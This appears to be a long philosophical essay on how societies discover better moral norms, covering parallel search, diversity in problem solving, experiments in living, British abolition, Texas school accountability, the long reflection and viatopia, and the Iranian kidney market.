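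Making only nearby improvements also has a drawback, since it leaves the prisons at 5. Page points out that the more rugged the landscape, the more rules a society may have to change at once to escape a local peak. With twenty yes-or-no rules, there are 190 pairs to consider and 4,845 sets of four, and the effects of changing four rules together are much harder to predict. Page considers averaging many people's estimates of how good a distant arrangement would be, but that works only if their errors cancel out. He concludes that Gaus has no solution to this problem.

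Gaus offers an analogy that suggests a partial solution. A manufacturer can put most of its research teams on small improvements and a few on radical designs. Societies could divide the search similarly.

### Three societies instead of one

Suppose three societies each start with one of the four combinations of prison rules, chosen at random, and then make the best single change available. A society with only one reform will add the other, so three of the four starting points lead to 8, and a single society has a 75 per cent chance of getting there. The chance that all three societies start with neither reform is 1 in 64, so the chance that at least one reaches 8 is 63/64, or about 98 per cent. If the societies instead choose at random among the changes that improve their position, some will repeal the one reform they have and end at 5. The chance that at least one reaches 8 then falls to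 7/8.

These figures hold only if the societies start independently. If all three inherited their prisons from the same empire, they start in the same place and together do no better than one would. The merging of peasant cultures that worries Hanson may have another drawback, since it leaves fewer separate starting points.

The other societies must also recognise the better result and copy both reforms. A visitor who notices only that the successful society has no solitary confinement may recommend ending it in his own country, which would take that country to 3. He may not realise that the guards are part of the explanation.

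Copying the wrong society can be worse than not copying. Suppose two of three societies have reached a score of 8, while the third is at 5 and is the richest because it spends little on guards. If the others copy it for its wealth, the average score falls from 7 to 5. Copying the strongest society has the same problem if it is strong because of its army. Parallel search makes it more likely that some society finds a good arrangement, but whether that arrangement spreads still depends on how societies choose which one to copy.

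### Copying too soon

Even when societies copy for the right reasons, copying too early can leave them all with a worse result. Suppose three societies start with scores of 5, 3 and 4, and compare results before changing anything. The second and third copy the first, and all three get stuck at 5. If each first makes one change on its own, the second and third reach 8, and the first can then copy them.

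David Lazer and Allan Friedman found this pattern in simulations published in 2007, and Michelini and Osorio reproduced it in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, using an NK model with 30 simulated scientists. When every scientist could see everyone else's current solution, they quickly adopted the best one available and often got stuck with it. When they were arranged in a ring and could see only their neighbours' solutions, they improved more slowly but ended up with better ones.

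The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion about scientists choosing between rival approaches. A few unlucky early results can make a closely connected group abandon the better approach, whereas in a loosely connected group some members may keep testing it because they haven't heard of those results. Later work cited by Michelini and Osorio found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is especially hard. Copying less eagerly may also help. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) found that simulated agents who copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform agents who always copied the best one they knew.

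The delay is more serious in morality than in most science. In a ring of twenty societies, a discovery takes ten rounds to reach the society on the far side, but only one round if all the societies are connected. If the discovery is that slavery is wrong and each round takes 25 years, people in the last society remain enslaved for 250 years after the discovery. Waiting makes more sense when the existing rule does little harm, or when the societies can agree to work separately for a few years and then compare results.

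### Do diverse groups search better?

A single group can also explore several routes if its members search in different ways. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four options, a to d, in rising order of value. One person can get from a to b and from c to d, and another can get only from b to c. Starting from a, the first person alone gets stuck at b, and the second cannot move. If they take turns, they reach d.

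Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated groups searching a circle of 2,000 options, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each problem solver had three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and checked the options that many places ahead, moving whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck because it could find no higher value, the next took over. With numbers up to 20, there were 6,840 possible solvers. Ten chosen at random reached an average value of 96.08, while the ten best individual performers reached 93.52. The best performers used similar numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

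Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability" and proved a theorem giving conditions under which a random group of problem solvers beats a group of the best ones. The theorem became influential, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to defend democracy.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated, because it can fail if two options have the same value, and trivial once corrected. She imagined six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every kind at least once, and the theorem's assumptions imply that all six together always find the best option. Choosing the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly give fifty copies of the best kind, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group therefore wins only because it includes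 every kind of solver.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness.

Page replied in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study* that the missing assumption was a technicality, because two random values almost never tie. He said the theorem described an extreme case in which the random group always wins, and that random groups still won surprisingly often in simulations that didn't meet its conditions.

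That answers the charge of falsehood better than the charge of triviality. The simulation results also depend on the set-up, and groups of the best performers can do better than diverse groups on smoother landscapes. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise using the result to argue for democracy over rule by experts.

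The simpler point, that a group gets stuck only where all its members do, survives these criticisms. But different viewpoints may not be enough. In the prison example, a guard might propose hiring and a former prisoner might propose ending solitary confinement. A group that considers these proposals one at a time will correctly reject both. If the two bargain, each accepting the other's proposal in return for their own, they will adopt both and reach 8. Page describes a similar suggestion by the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in which a bargain combines several people's small changes into a larger one. Bargains can also combine two bad proposals, as when legislators trade votes.

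### When people see different landscapes

Hong and Page assume that all solvers agree about which of two options is better. Romaniega notes that standard political philosophy does not share this assumption. The guard and the former prisoner may disagree about how much a prisoner's suffering matters. If they do, one may rank an option above similar ones while the other ranks it below them.

Gaus thinks that someone with different values may explore an arrangement that another person would never have considered, and that it may turn out to be good by that person's standards too. But he also thinks that the more two people's outlooks differ, the harder it is for either to understand what the other has found.

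Michelini and Osorio simulated groups of scientists who judged solutions by different standards. Groups whose members shared only their favourite solutions with a few neighbours did badly, because one scientist's favourite was often useless to another. But when everyone shared every solution they tried, including the ones they rejected, scientists sometimes found what they needed among the solutions others had rejected, and moderately diverse groups outperformed groups with a single standard. In one set-up, this happened once the scientists had about a 30 per cent chance of disagreeing over each element of a solution.

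This is encouraging for people choosing how to spend their own lives, since each can take a different lesson from the same reports. It is less relevant to laws. Michelini and Osorio measured success by how well each scientist's solution met their own standards. By that measure, a slaveholder who finds a more profitable way to run his plantation counts as a success, and his slaves' judgement counts only if they are in the group. The scientists could also each adopt a different solution, whereas a country has to settle on one law about slavery. And the simulated scientists knew at once how well any reported solution met their standards. Gaus doubts that people can do this for unfamiliar societies.

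Gaus hopes that intermediaries can help. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may dismiss each other completely, but the atheist may listen to a broad-minded secular scientist, who listens to a Catholic scientist, who listens to the evangelical. Michelini and Osorio's simulations show a weakness in such chains. An intermediary who sees no value in an idea may not pass it on, so Gaus's chain needs people who will report fairly on ideas they reject.

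### Moving to a better community

People who cannot change their community's rules may be able to move somewhere with better ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework for utopia in which people could found communities with almost any rules, from monasteries to communes, provided that nobody had to join or stay. Unpopular communities would lose their members, and since people want different things, he expected many kinds to survive. This process selects communities by the judgement of people who have lived under their rules, which is usually a better guide than wealth or military strength.

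Movement is most informative when people give up a lot to leave and few go the other way. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. That is good evidence that life was worse in the East, at least for those who left. But it doesn't show how much the secret police mattered to them compared with higher wages. People who move accept all of a place's rules, along with its jobs and weather, so migration is weak evidence about any one rule.

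Counting arrivals also leaves out people who can't afford to move. Suppose one estate gives each of its 100 landowners a life worth 9 and each of its 900 labourers a life worth 2, while another gives everyone a life worth 6. If only landowners can pay for the journey, they will move to the first estate. An observer who counted arrivals would then wrongly pick that estate, where the average life is worth 2.7.

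Prisoners, slaves and young children cannot leave their communities, and some adults have nowhere that will admit them. A community may also harm outsiders, who cannot leave it because they never belonged to it, as European slave traders harmed Africans. Nozick's framework gives adults a right to leave, but somebody has to enforce it, as Sandefur pointed out. And those who leave may be those who would have pushed hardest for reform, a problem Hirschman raised in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

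Gaus objects that communities of like-minded people would lose contact with the outsiders who could show them what they were missing. He prefers a society in which people who share one rule live among others who don't. American students in the 1960s, for example, could follow new sexual norms without first persuading the rest of the country. They could not change the rules of property this way, because those rules work only if nearly everyone follows them.

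## Learning from experiments in living

The students who tried new sexual norms in the 1960s found out what it was like to live by them, which is hard to learn from argument. John Stuart Mill thought societies should use this kind of knowledge. In a passage from chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, reproduced in *Experiments in Living* (Lee, 2003), he called for "different experiments of living", so long as they did not injure others, and wanted the worth of different ways of life to be "proved practically". He thought custom preserves what earlier people learned, but that their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, and what suited them may not suit someone else.

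Trying something new is a test only if someone predicts how it will turn out and the prediction could be wrong.

### Mill's upbringing as a test

In a 1991 paper on Mill, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that his own life was an experiment in living that tested Jeremy Bentham's theory. As *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains, Bentham thought that pleasures do not differ in quality and that the link between a pleasure and its object is arbitrary. If so, a teacher should be able to make a child enjoy almost anything by attaching praise to it.

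Mill's father, a friend of Bentham's, tried roughly that. He started his son on Greek at three, kept him away from other boys, and taught him to find his happiness in everyone else's. It seemed to work. Levine, in *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*, quotes Mill's recollection that after reading Bentham in 1821 he wanted to be "a reformer of the world" and identified his happiness entirely with that aim.

Bentham's theory implied that a reformer would be delighted to see his reforms succeed. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and was depressed for months. The theory offered no remedy. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure in nature and quiet thought that had nothing to do with reform.

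Mill still believed that happiness is the aim of life, but he revised many of his other views. He concluded that people usually find happiness by pursuing something else, and that educating the feelings matters as well as training the intellect. Later he argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which Bentham had denied.

According to Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), Anderson's standard for such a test requires a conception of the good to be personally compelling and to explain both the crisis and the recovery. That standard is rather easy to meet. Two men who give up drink after joining different churches can each explain his crisis and recovery by his new religion.

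Mill's depression could also be explained by overwork, loneliness or fear of his father, and many people recover from depression without reading poetry. His experience is therefore stronger evidence against Bentham's view than for Wordsworth's. The claim that training can make any object a source of lasting happiness is so general that one clear failure counts against it, but one person's recovery is little evidence of what makes other people's lives go well.

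### Can a test change how people score it?

The American pragmatist John Dewey extended the idea to moral judgments in general and treated them as hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought we test a value judgment by acting on it and seeing whether it solves our problem with acceptable side effects, and whether living by a different judgment would work better. Suppose two parents decide that harsh punishment will make their son honest. If he starts lying more skilfully, they have learned that punishment doesn't work. They may also realise that they wanted his trust, and that the number of lies they caught was a poor measure of it.

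One of Schliesser's readers objects that we can learn about means from experience only once we have agreed on ends. A planter who judges a plantation by its barrels of sugar and a slave who judges it by his hours of rest will rate it differently, and they can't determine whose rating is right from the plantation's accounts.

Pragmatists reply that an experiment in living can change the standards by which people judge it. Mill at first judged his life by the progress of reform, but he came to judge it partly by things he had not known he could enjoy. Anderson makes a related point in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. She says people often regret a decision even though they had all the information when they made it, because they did not know how they would respond to living with the facts.

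Experience can also make people's value judgments worse. A recruit to a gang may feel sick at the first beating and nothing at the tenth, and he might describe this as having learned that beatings don't matter. But his new attitude probably depends on not listening to the people he beats, whereas Mill's love of poetry did not require him to ignore anybody. This distinction assumes that victims deserve a hearing, so the test still relies on a moral premise. That premise is much weaker than a full theory of the good, though, and people who disagree about most other things can accept it.

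In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging changes in a whole society's norms by how they came about. If people changed a norm through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norm is better, and this reasoning does not assume in advance that it is. She names two such processes, reducing bias and experiments in living, and illustrates both with the abolition of slavery.

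### Argument and resistance in British abolition

Anderson thinks argument alone often fails because people with power over others confuse what they want with what is right. Her example is the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem. In 1781 he argued that slavery violated the slaves' rights, but he wanted to free most of them only after decades. According to Tam's summary of Anderson in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantations would collapse, and that the masters could use the delay to teach their slaves to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. He had reached the right principle about slavery through argument, then used untested predictions as an excuse to postpone acting on it.

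Anderson uses "contention" for what people do to show they reject the rules imposed on them. Slaves ran away, broke tools and walked off plantations without a pass. By the 1820s, enslaved people across the British Empire were also taking complaints about their treatment to colonial magistrates. The case files went to London, where abolitionists used them to press for emancipation. In December 1831, up to 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 slaves joined a revolt led by a Baptist deacon, Samuel Sharpe, who had planned a peaceful strike. Troops crushed it within eleven days, but Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. By then about a fifth of British people over 15 had signed a petition for abolition.

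These actions were evidence as well as pressure. Slavery's defenders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers. Anderson points out that slaves in the American South kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in large numbers asking to be enslaved.

Tam objects that the British campaign was less democratic than Anderson's theory requires. Most of the people who founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up slave-grown sugar were white Britons, and the slaves took no equal or direct part. In Tam's view, Britons already knew that slavery was wrong, and the campaign moved them by appealing to national honour. This account fits Tam's case, the 1807 ban on the slave trade, better than emancipation, because the court cases and the Jamaican revolt came between the two. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign's beginnings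 in the 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution. If Tam and Brown are right, Britons acted on a true belief about slavery, but much of what made them act was not evidence about it.

Contention can also serve bad causes. Mobs rioted against abolitionists in New York in 1833 and 1834, and the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that social movements can be reactionary. A protest is better evidence against a rule when the protesters bear its costs, so the slaves in Jamaica could testify about slavery in a way that the New York rioters could not.

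### Emancipation as a trial

Emancipation began on 1 August 1834. Parliament granted the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing. Most of the freed people had to keep working for their former masters as "apprentices", for up to 45 hours a week without wages, until public pressure ended the arrangement in 1838. In 1853 the Westminster Review called emancipation a "great philanthropic experiment". Defenders of slavery had expected it to lead to revenge and idleness, while many abolitionists had expected free workers to grow more sugar than slaves had.

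The freed people did not massacre the planters. Sugar output fell by about half in Jamaica between the last decade of slavery and the 1840s, but held up in Antigua and Barbados. In 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed the fall on high wages and the planters' difficulty in getting steady labour, and many people concluded that the freed slaves were lazy. In 1862 the American abolitionist Lydia Maria Child, in *The Right Way the Safe Way*, was still trying to correct the common belief that emancipation had ruined the islands.

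Tam reports Anderson's explanation that freed people had better things to do than grow sugar for someone else. They planted food for their families, recovered from injuries and spent time at home. The difference between the islands supports her. Jamaica had spare land where families could farm for themselves, while Antigua and Barbados had very little, so people there had to keep working for the planters. Sugar production held up best where freed people had the fewest alternatives, so an official who used it to judge the success of emancipation would have ranked the islands in almost the reverse of the correct order.

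The trial refuted Condorcet's prediction of mobs, but it did not produce the extra sugar that some abolitionists had promised. It did not test whether slavery was wrong. The owners would have had no right to their slaves even if the sugar industry had vanished, so nobody should have waited for the results before deciding that slavery was wrong.

Practice added a better idea of what freedom should include. White abolitionists had often pictured a free man as a plantation hand with wages, but many freed people wanted to work for themselves. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that after slavery in each of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people's disputes over the terms of work won them more freedom than the abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

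### Democratic experimentalism

Nobody designed emancipation so that other countries could learn from it. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, propose a form of government that would make such learning routine:

1. A central body sets a broad aim, such as teaching every child to read.
2. Local units, such as schools, choose their own means.
3. Each unit reports its results in a form that allows comparison.
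4. Units that do badly study the ones that do better.
5. The central body revises its standards in the light of the results, and sometimes the aim itself.

Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, stress that the centre measures performance to keep everyone learning. The scheme partly answers Hayek. Teachers act on what they know about their own pupils without having to explain it to a ministry, which sees only the results, much as buyers of tin see only its price. But a price is hard to fake because someone has to pay it, whereas a school can report a false number.

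American school reform shows both the promise and the danger of such experiments. The legal scholars James Liebman and Charles Sabel called it a public laboratory that Dewey had barely imagined, and Tushnet (2003) wrote a broadly sympathetic response to their article. Texas was one of their main examples. From 1993 the state rated schools by test results and dropout rates, and it counted black, Hispanic, white and poor pupils separately, so a school that failed to teach one group could no longer earn a good rating on its average. In this respect Texas had changed what counted as success as well as the means of achieving it.

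Scores on Texas's state test rose quickly, and the gap between white and minority pupils narrowed. In 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation compared these scores with results from a national test that carried no consequences for schools. On the national test, ten-year-olds in Texas had improved faster in mathematics than those in the rest of the country, but the racial gap had not narrowed.

The dropout figures were worse. In 2003 a state audit of 16 Houston schools found that they should have counted as dropouts more than half of the about 5,500 pupils who had left in one year, but had not. Errors like these can make a school look better than it is. Suppose 700 of a school's 1,000 pupils would pass the test. If 100 of the other 300 drop out and the school records them as having moved away, its pass rate rises from 70 to 78 per cent without any pupil learning more, and its dropout rate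 stays at zero.

By then the federal government had copied much of the Texas approach in a national law that President George W. Bush signed in January 2002.

The failure came from letting schools report on themselves while rewarding them for what they reported, not from local discretion. People outside the schools discovered it through a different test and an audit. The pupils missing from the record were also the ones the schools had served worst, and even an honest survey of those still enrolled would have left them out.

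### Who runs the trials and who judges them

Robert Owen ran a cotton-mill village at New Lanark in Scotland in the early nineteenth century and presented it as an experiment. He housed his workers better than other owners did, sent their children to school before the children started work, and made a large profit. Schliesser notes that Owen published neither his methods nor his data, taught his principles to the villagers' children from an early age, and then declared those principles valid for all times and circumstances. The villagers' good conduct may have owed something to his principles, but they had little say in the experiment, and Owen reported the results himself while he was their employer.

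Ryan Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, argues that a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject its consensus and try alternatives, rather than by reasons everyone shares. He wants people with different values to develop new ways of living together. He thinks these trials should never end, and that some should be large enough to test what people owe one another as well as what makes a single life good. On this view, Owen's village at New Lanark needed rivals run on other principles, and no result there could have settled the matter permanently.

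A permanent competition still needs a way to decide which trials have gone well. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who follows Dewey, offers one in *Moral Progress* (2021). For him, moral inquiry starts when someone complains about how an arrangement treats them. The complaint is justified if it would be upheld in an ideal conversation where everyone affected took part, used the best available information, and looked for an outcome that all could live with. Real conversations fall well short of this, so Kitcher wants institutions that seek out complaints from people who struggle to be heard.

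Muldoon's proposal makes it more likely that somebody will try a good arrangement, and Kitcher's makes it harder to call an arrangement good while it is hurting people. Neither fully addresses those who cannot speak for themselves, such as animals and infants. Someone has to represent them, and representatives make mistakes. Black abolitionists, for example, had to correct white abolitionists who sought pity and protection for slaves when the slaves wanted political and legal rights.

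### Conditions for an informative trial

These cases suggest five conditions for learning much from a trial:

1. People enter it voluntarily.
2. They can leave without being ruined.
3. Beforehand, they write down what they expect and what they would count as failure.
4. Those who fare worst give evidence, including those who leave.
5. The trial lasts long enough for slow effects to appear.

Voluntary entry protects people, but it makes results harder to generalise, because the people who join are seldom typical. Suppose ordinary life is worth 5 to everyone, while life in a commune is worth 8 to the 20 per cent of people it suits and 3 to the rest. If only the people it suits join, every member will truthfully report a life worth 8. But if the whole country adopted the commune's rules, the average would fall from 5 to 4. Departures have the same effect, since a survey of current members leaves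 out everyone who disliked the commune and left.

When more people apply than a trial can take, the organisers can choose by lottery and compare those who got in with those who didn't. This shows how the trial affected applicants, but not how it would affect people who never wanted to join. Following up with people who leave the trial is cheaper and often more informative.

The kibbutzim, Israeli farming communities whose members shared their property, show why it matters how long an experiment in living runs and whether people can leave it. In most of them, children slept in communal houses, away from their parents. The founders hoped this would free women from domestic work and attach children to the group. The children had not chosen the arrangement, and the adults who had chosen it could take little property with them if they left. A report after five years would have contained little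 except the founders' hopes, because the communities could not hear from people raised in the system until those children had grown up and become parents. Many of these parents wanted their own children at home, and by the late 1990s the communal sleeping houses had gone.

Adaptation is harder to detect than self-selection because it changes the witnesses. People who can't escape bad conditions often lower their expectations until they no longer feel deprived. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote that an owner could keep a slave contented only by keeping him from thinking. He also noticed that slaves with cruel masters wished for kind ones, but wished to be free once they had them. Complaints can therefore increase as conditions improve, and a government that judged reforms by counting complaints might abandon one just as it began to work.

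A written record of expectations helps here. If workers say before a trial that a twelve-hour day would be intolerable, and two years later say it is fine, the record shows that either the job or the workers have changed, but not which. To help find out, the organisers can ask people who have since moved to shorter hours whether they would go back to twelve-hour days.

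## Choosing a process for an open moral question

When some workers say that a twelve-hour day is fine and others say they would never go back to it, deciding whom to believe requires a standard, as does any other way of filtering what spreads. People develop standards through reflection, but the social processes they are examining also shaped how they think, so their standard may contain the error they are looking for. A second standard for checking the first would have the same problem, as would every standard after it.

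*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses an image from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to illustrate the problem with judging past values by our own and seeing progress. Friends stand along a beach at sunset. Each sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and may feel lucky to be standing in just the right place.

### Living with the regress

A general sceptic concludes that nobody knows anything about right and wrong. The regress may justify this in theory, but a sceptic still has to live under some rules, and refusing to judge them leaves the existing ones in force. For example, a legislator who abstains from a vote on paying kidney donors helps keep the current ban.

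It is more useful to use one process to correct another. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes how philosophers do this with their own beliefs. They test a general theory against their judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems weaker. Any judgment can be questioned, but they never have to question all of them at once. Societies can do something similar. Slaves' complaints to colonial magistrates helped correct a market that rewarded slavery, and an audit corrected the records that Houston's schools kept about themselves. But two people who start with different convictions can both correct them carefully and still disagree.

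Another response is to trust whatever survives many different tests. Suppose a good norm passes any given test 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent. If the tests err independently, a norm that started with even odds of being good has odds of 8 to 1 after passing three. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that all the tests share a bias that lets through any norm people are used to, the odds after three passes fall to about 3.6 to 1. After ten passes they are only about 2 to 1, because even a good norm would rarely pass ten fair tests, so the shared bias becomes the more likely explanation. A few tests that differ in kind, such as testimony, an audit and a trial, are therefore better evidence than many similar ones.

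### Hanson against the long reflection

The long reflection, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, is an attempt to do all this checking with plenty of time. Hanson objects mainly that nobody could stop the world for long enough. People tend to make choices that fit with other people's, so within a few decades small local changes add up to large ones that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided to build the world's cities around the car, for example, but rebuilding them now would be very hard. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to world government. People would get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

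The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* adds a related objection. Making the world safe enough for reflection may require the same large, irreversible decisions, on matters such as global governance, that people were meant to postpone until they had reflected.

Some of Hanson's critics grant that the long reflection sounds dystopian but think unguided competition would be worse. They fear that AI will destroy humanity, or that economic pressure will reshape people until little of what anyone now values is left. Hanson had described a world of the second kind in *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds running on computers do nearly all the work. He replied that this world probably contains more of what he values than today's does, and that he would prefer it to an endless reflection. The two sides therefore disagree partly about values, and better predictions about competition would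 not resolve that part of the disagreement.

Another critic suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of degree, since people could undo almost anything except extinction if they devoted enough resources to it. A workable plan would therefore need a limit on the resources required to reverse a change. Hanson makes a good case that stopping change would be difficult and dangerous, but that is no reason to think the changes will be good.

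### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) has since proposed a looser aim. He calls it viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which keeps her options open when she has no idea what career she wants. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions by reflection. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

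MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, which he rejects because past utopias look terrible to later generations. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees more merit in this, but doubts it can guide people when advanced AI brings many huge problems at once. For instance, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

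A reader suggested that competitive markets might already be a route to viatopia, provided that governments prevented monopolies and taxed the harm that trade does to others. Ord replied that the economic theorems behind this idea are weaker than people think. They show that a perfect market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. Reaching a good outcome may first require a massive redistribution of wealth, and the market does not determine who should receive it.

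Another reader asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill has a fair answer for goals such as avoiding war, because they help on almost any moral view. His hope that better arguments will win is harder to defend. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so this part of viatopia faces the same regress.

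### Would people come to agree?

The disagreement would matter less if it faded as people reflected. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from MacAskill's research group Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that disagreement would probably persist even if everyone had superintelligent advisers. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about fulfilling desires may want very different worlds.

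Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If they wander at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 100 times as long would leave them 10 times as far apart. Scientists' beliefs don't usually drift apart like this, because evidence pulls them towards the same facts. Whether moral beliefs would drift depends on whether anything pulls on them in the same way.

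The essay gives reasons for doubt whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people who learn it don't act on it, or they may avoid learning it for fear of what it would demand. If there aren't, people will start from different convictions and reflect by different methods, so there is little reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want as much pleasure in the world as possible would have to agree about which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet.

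Agreement might also come too late, or make no difference. Besides extinction, Moorhouse and MacAskill name three things that could block a good outcome: competition might determine the future without anyone choosing it, false ideas might spread better than true ones, or early decisions might fix the outcome before people have finished thinking. They see more hope in bargains between groups with different values. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who care a lot could pay them to protect it. But bargaining also invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care pay him.

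These doubts concern a very demanding goal, a future at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. People need much less agreement to decide how to treat prisoners or kidney patients.

### Is more thinking enough?

Torges argues that hopes of a quick reflection with the help of AI confuse learning with changing what one values. AI can greatly speed up learning, where there are facts to find out. But changing one's values takes experience and practice, which he thinks happen at the pace of a human life. An AI system might correctly tell a man who wants revenge that a wiser version of him would have given it up, but he would still want revenge. The system could encourage or warn him, as a friend might, but he would have to do the changing himself.

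Mill's recovery fits this account, since nobody could have made him enjoy Wordsworth by predicting that he would. But some moral opinions change quickly once people learn the facts. A voter who supports solitary confinement because she thinks it is harmless may change her mind in an afternoon without changing her values. How much AI could shorten moral inquiry therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is factual.

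In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai argues that the main problem is human flaws rather than a shortage of thinking time. People are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they fall for flattery and plausible arguments, and much of their morality is a competition for status. If Dai is right, another thousand years of debate might only make them more confident in their mistakes. Dai's main hope is that humanity has somehow made progress on these flaws over very long periods, and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop it. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on judging past progress by present values.

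Ord replied that this is close to what he had always meant by the long reflection. He was wary of replacing the messy process of moral improvement with a formal one, which might get stuck. But Ord would make humanity safe before the reflection begins, while Dai thinks humanity cannot be safe until the correction is largely complete. Another reader observed that self-correction often starts with other people, who have different blind spots. This is a good reason to keep several processes running, so that each can expose errors in the others.

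### A procedure for questions that cannot wait

A legislator with a bill in front of her cannot wait for humanity to finish reflecting. She could go through five steps:

1. Separate the factual parts of the question, about what each option would cause, from the evaluative parts, about how much those effects matter.
2. Identify who would bear the costs, including people who can't speak for themselves.
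3. Ask whether a trial would be reversible, both for the law and for the people who took part.
4. Match each part of the question to a process that suits it.
5. Before starting, name the sign that would be a reason to stop relying on that process.

The table gives some likely matches.

| Part of the question | Process | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|
| What a new rule would cause | Pooled forecasts, made independently | The forecasters all rely on the same few studies |
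| What an existing rule is like to live under | Testimony, including from people who left | Witnesses are afraid, or nobody can trace those who did worst |
| How to weigh one group's interests against another's | Private judgments before and after discussion in mixed groups | Each group just moves further towards its initial majority |
| Which combination of rules works best | Different trials in different places | Places copy one another before results are in |
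| Whether to try something untested | A small, voluntary trial | Harm passes a limit that the organisers set beforehand |

The factual and moral parts of a question are rarely easy to separate. Calling a kidney sale exploitation, for example, both describes the seller's situation and condemns it. It helps to ask what change in the seller's situation would make the word no longer apply. If no change would, the objection is purely moral and no forecast will affect it.

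### Payment for kidneys: the ban and the Iranian market

In 2018 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney. The average wait was around four and a half years, and several thousand people died each year because they could not find a donor. A living person can usually donate one kidney and stay healthy, but the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to pay for an organ. Iran is the only country that allows it.

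Legislators wrote the ban on kidney sales about thirty years after the first successful kidney transplant, so it lacks the long record of an ancient custom, and it has had hardly any competing policies. Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues (2022), in *Kidneys for Sale?*, also report that transplant professionals from Iran say they are often prevented from presenting their data at international conferences and in journals. If so, the near-universal agreement on the ban fails Mill's test of open criticism and is weaker evidence that the ban is right than it appears to be.

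Iran's programme of paid kidney donation did not grow out of a moral theory either. According to *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs*, it began in 1988, after revolution, war and sanctions had left the country short of dialysis equipment. Iran now reports that it has no waiting list for kidneys. In *Kidneys for Sale*, a study of the market in Mashhad, Moeindarbari and Feizi (2022) call the system efficient and ethical, and say that the law and medical insurance protect donors.

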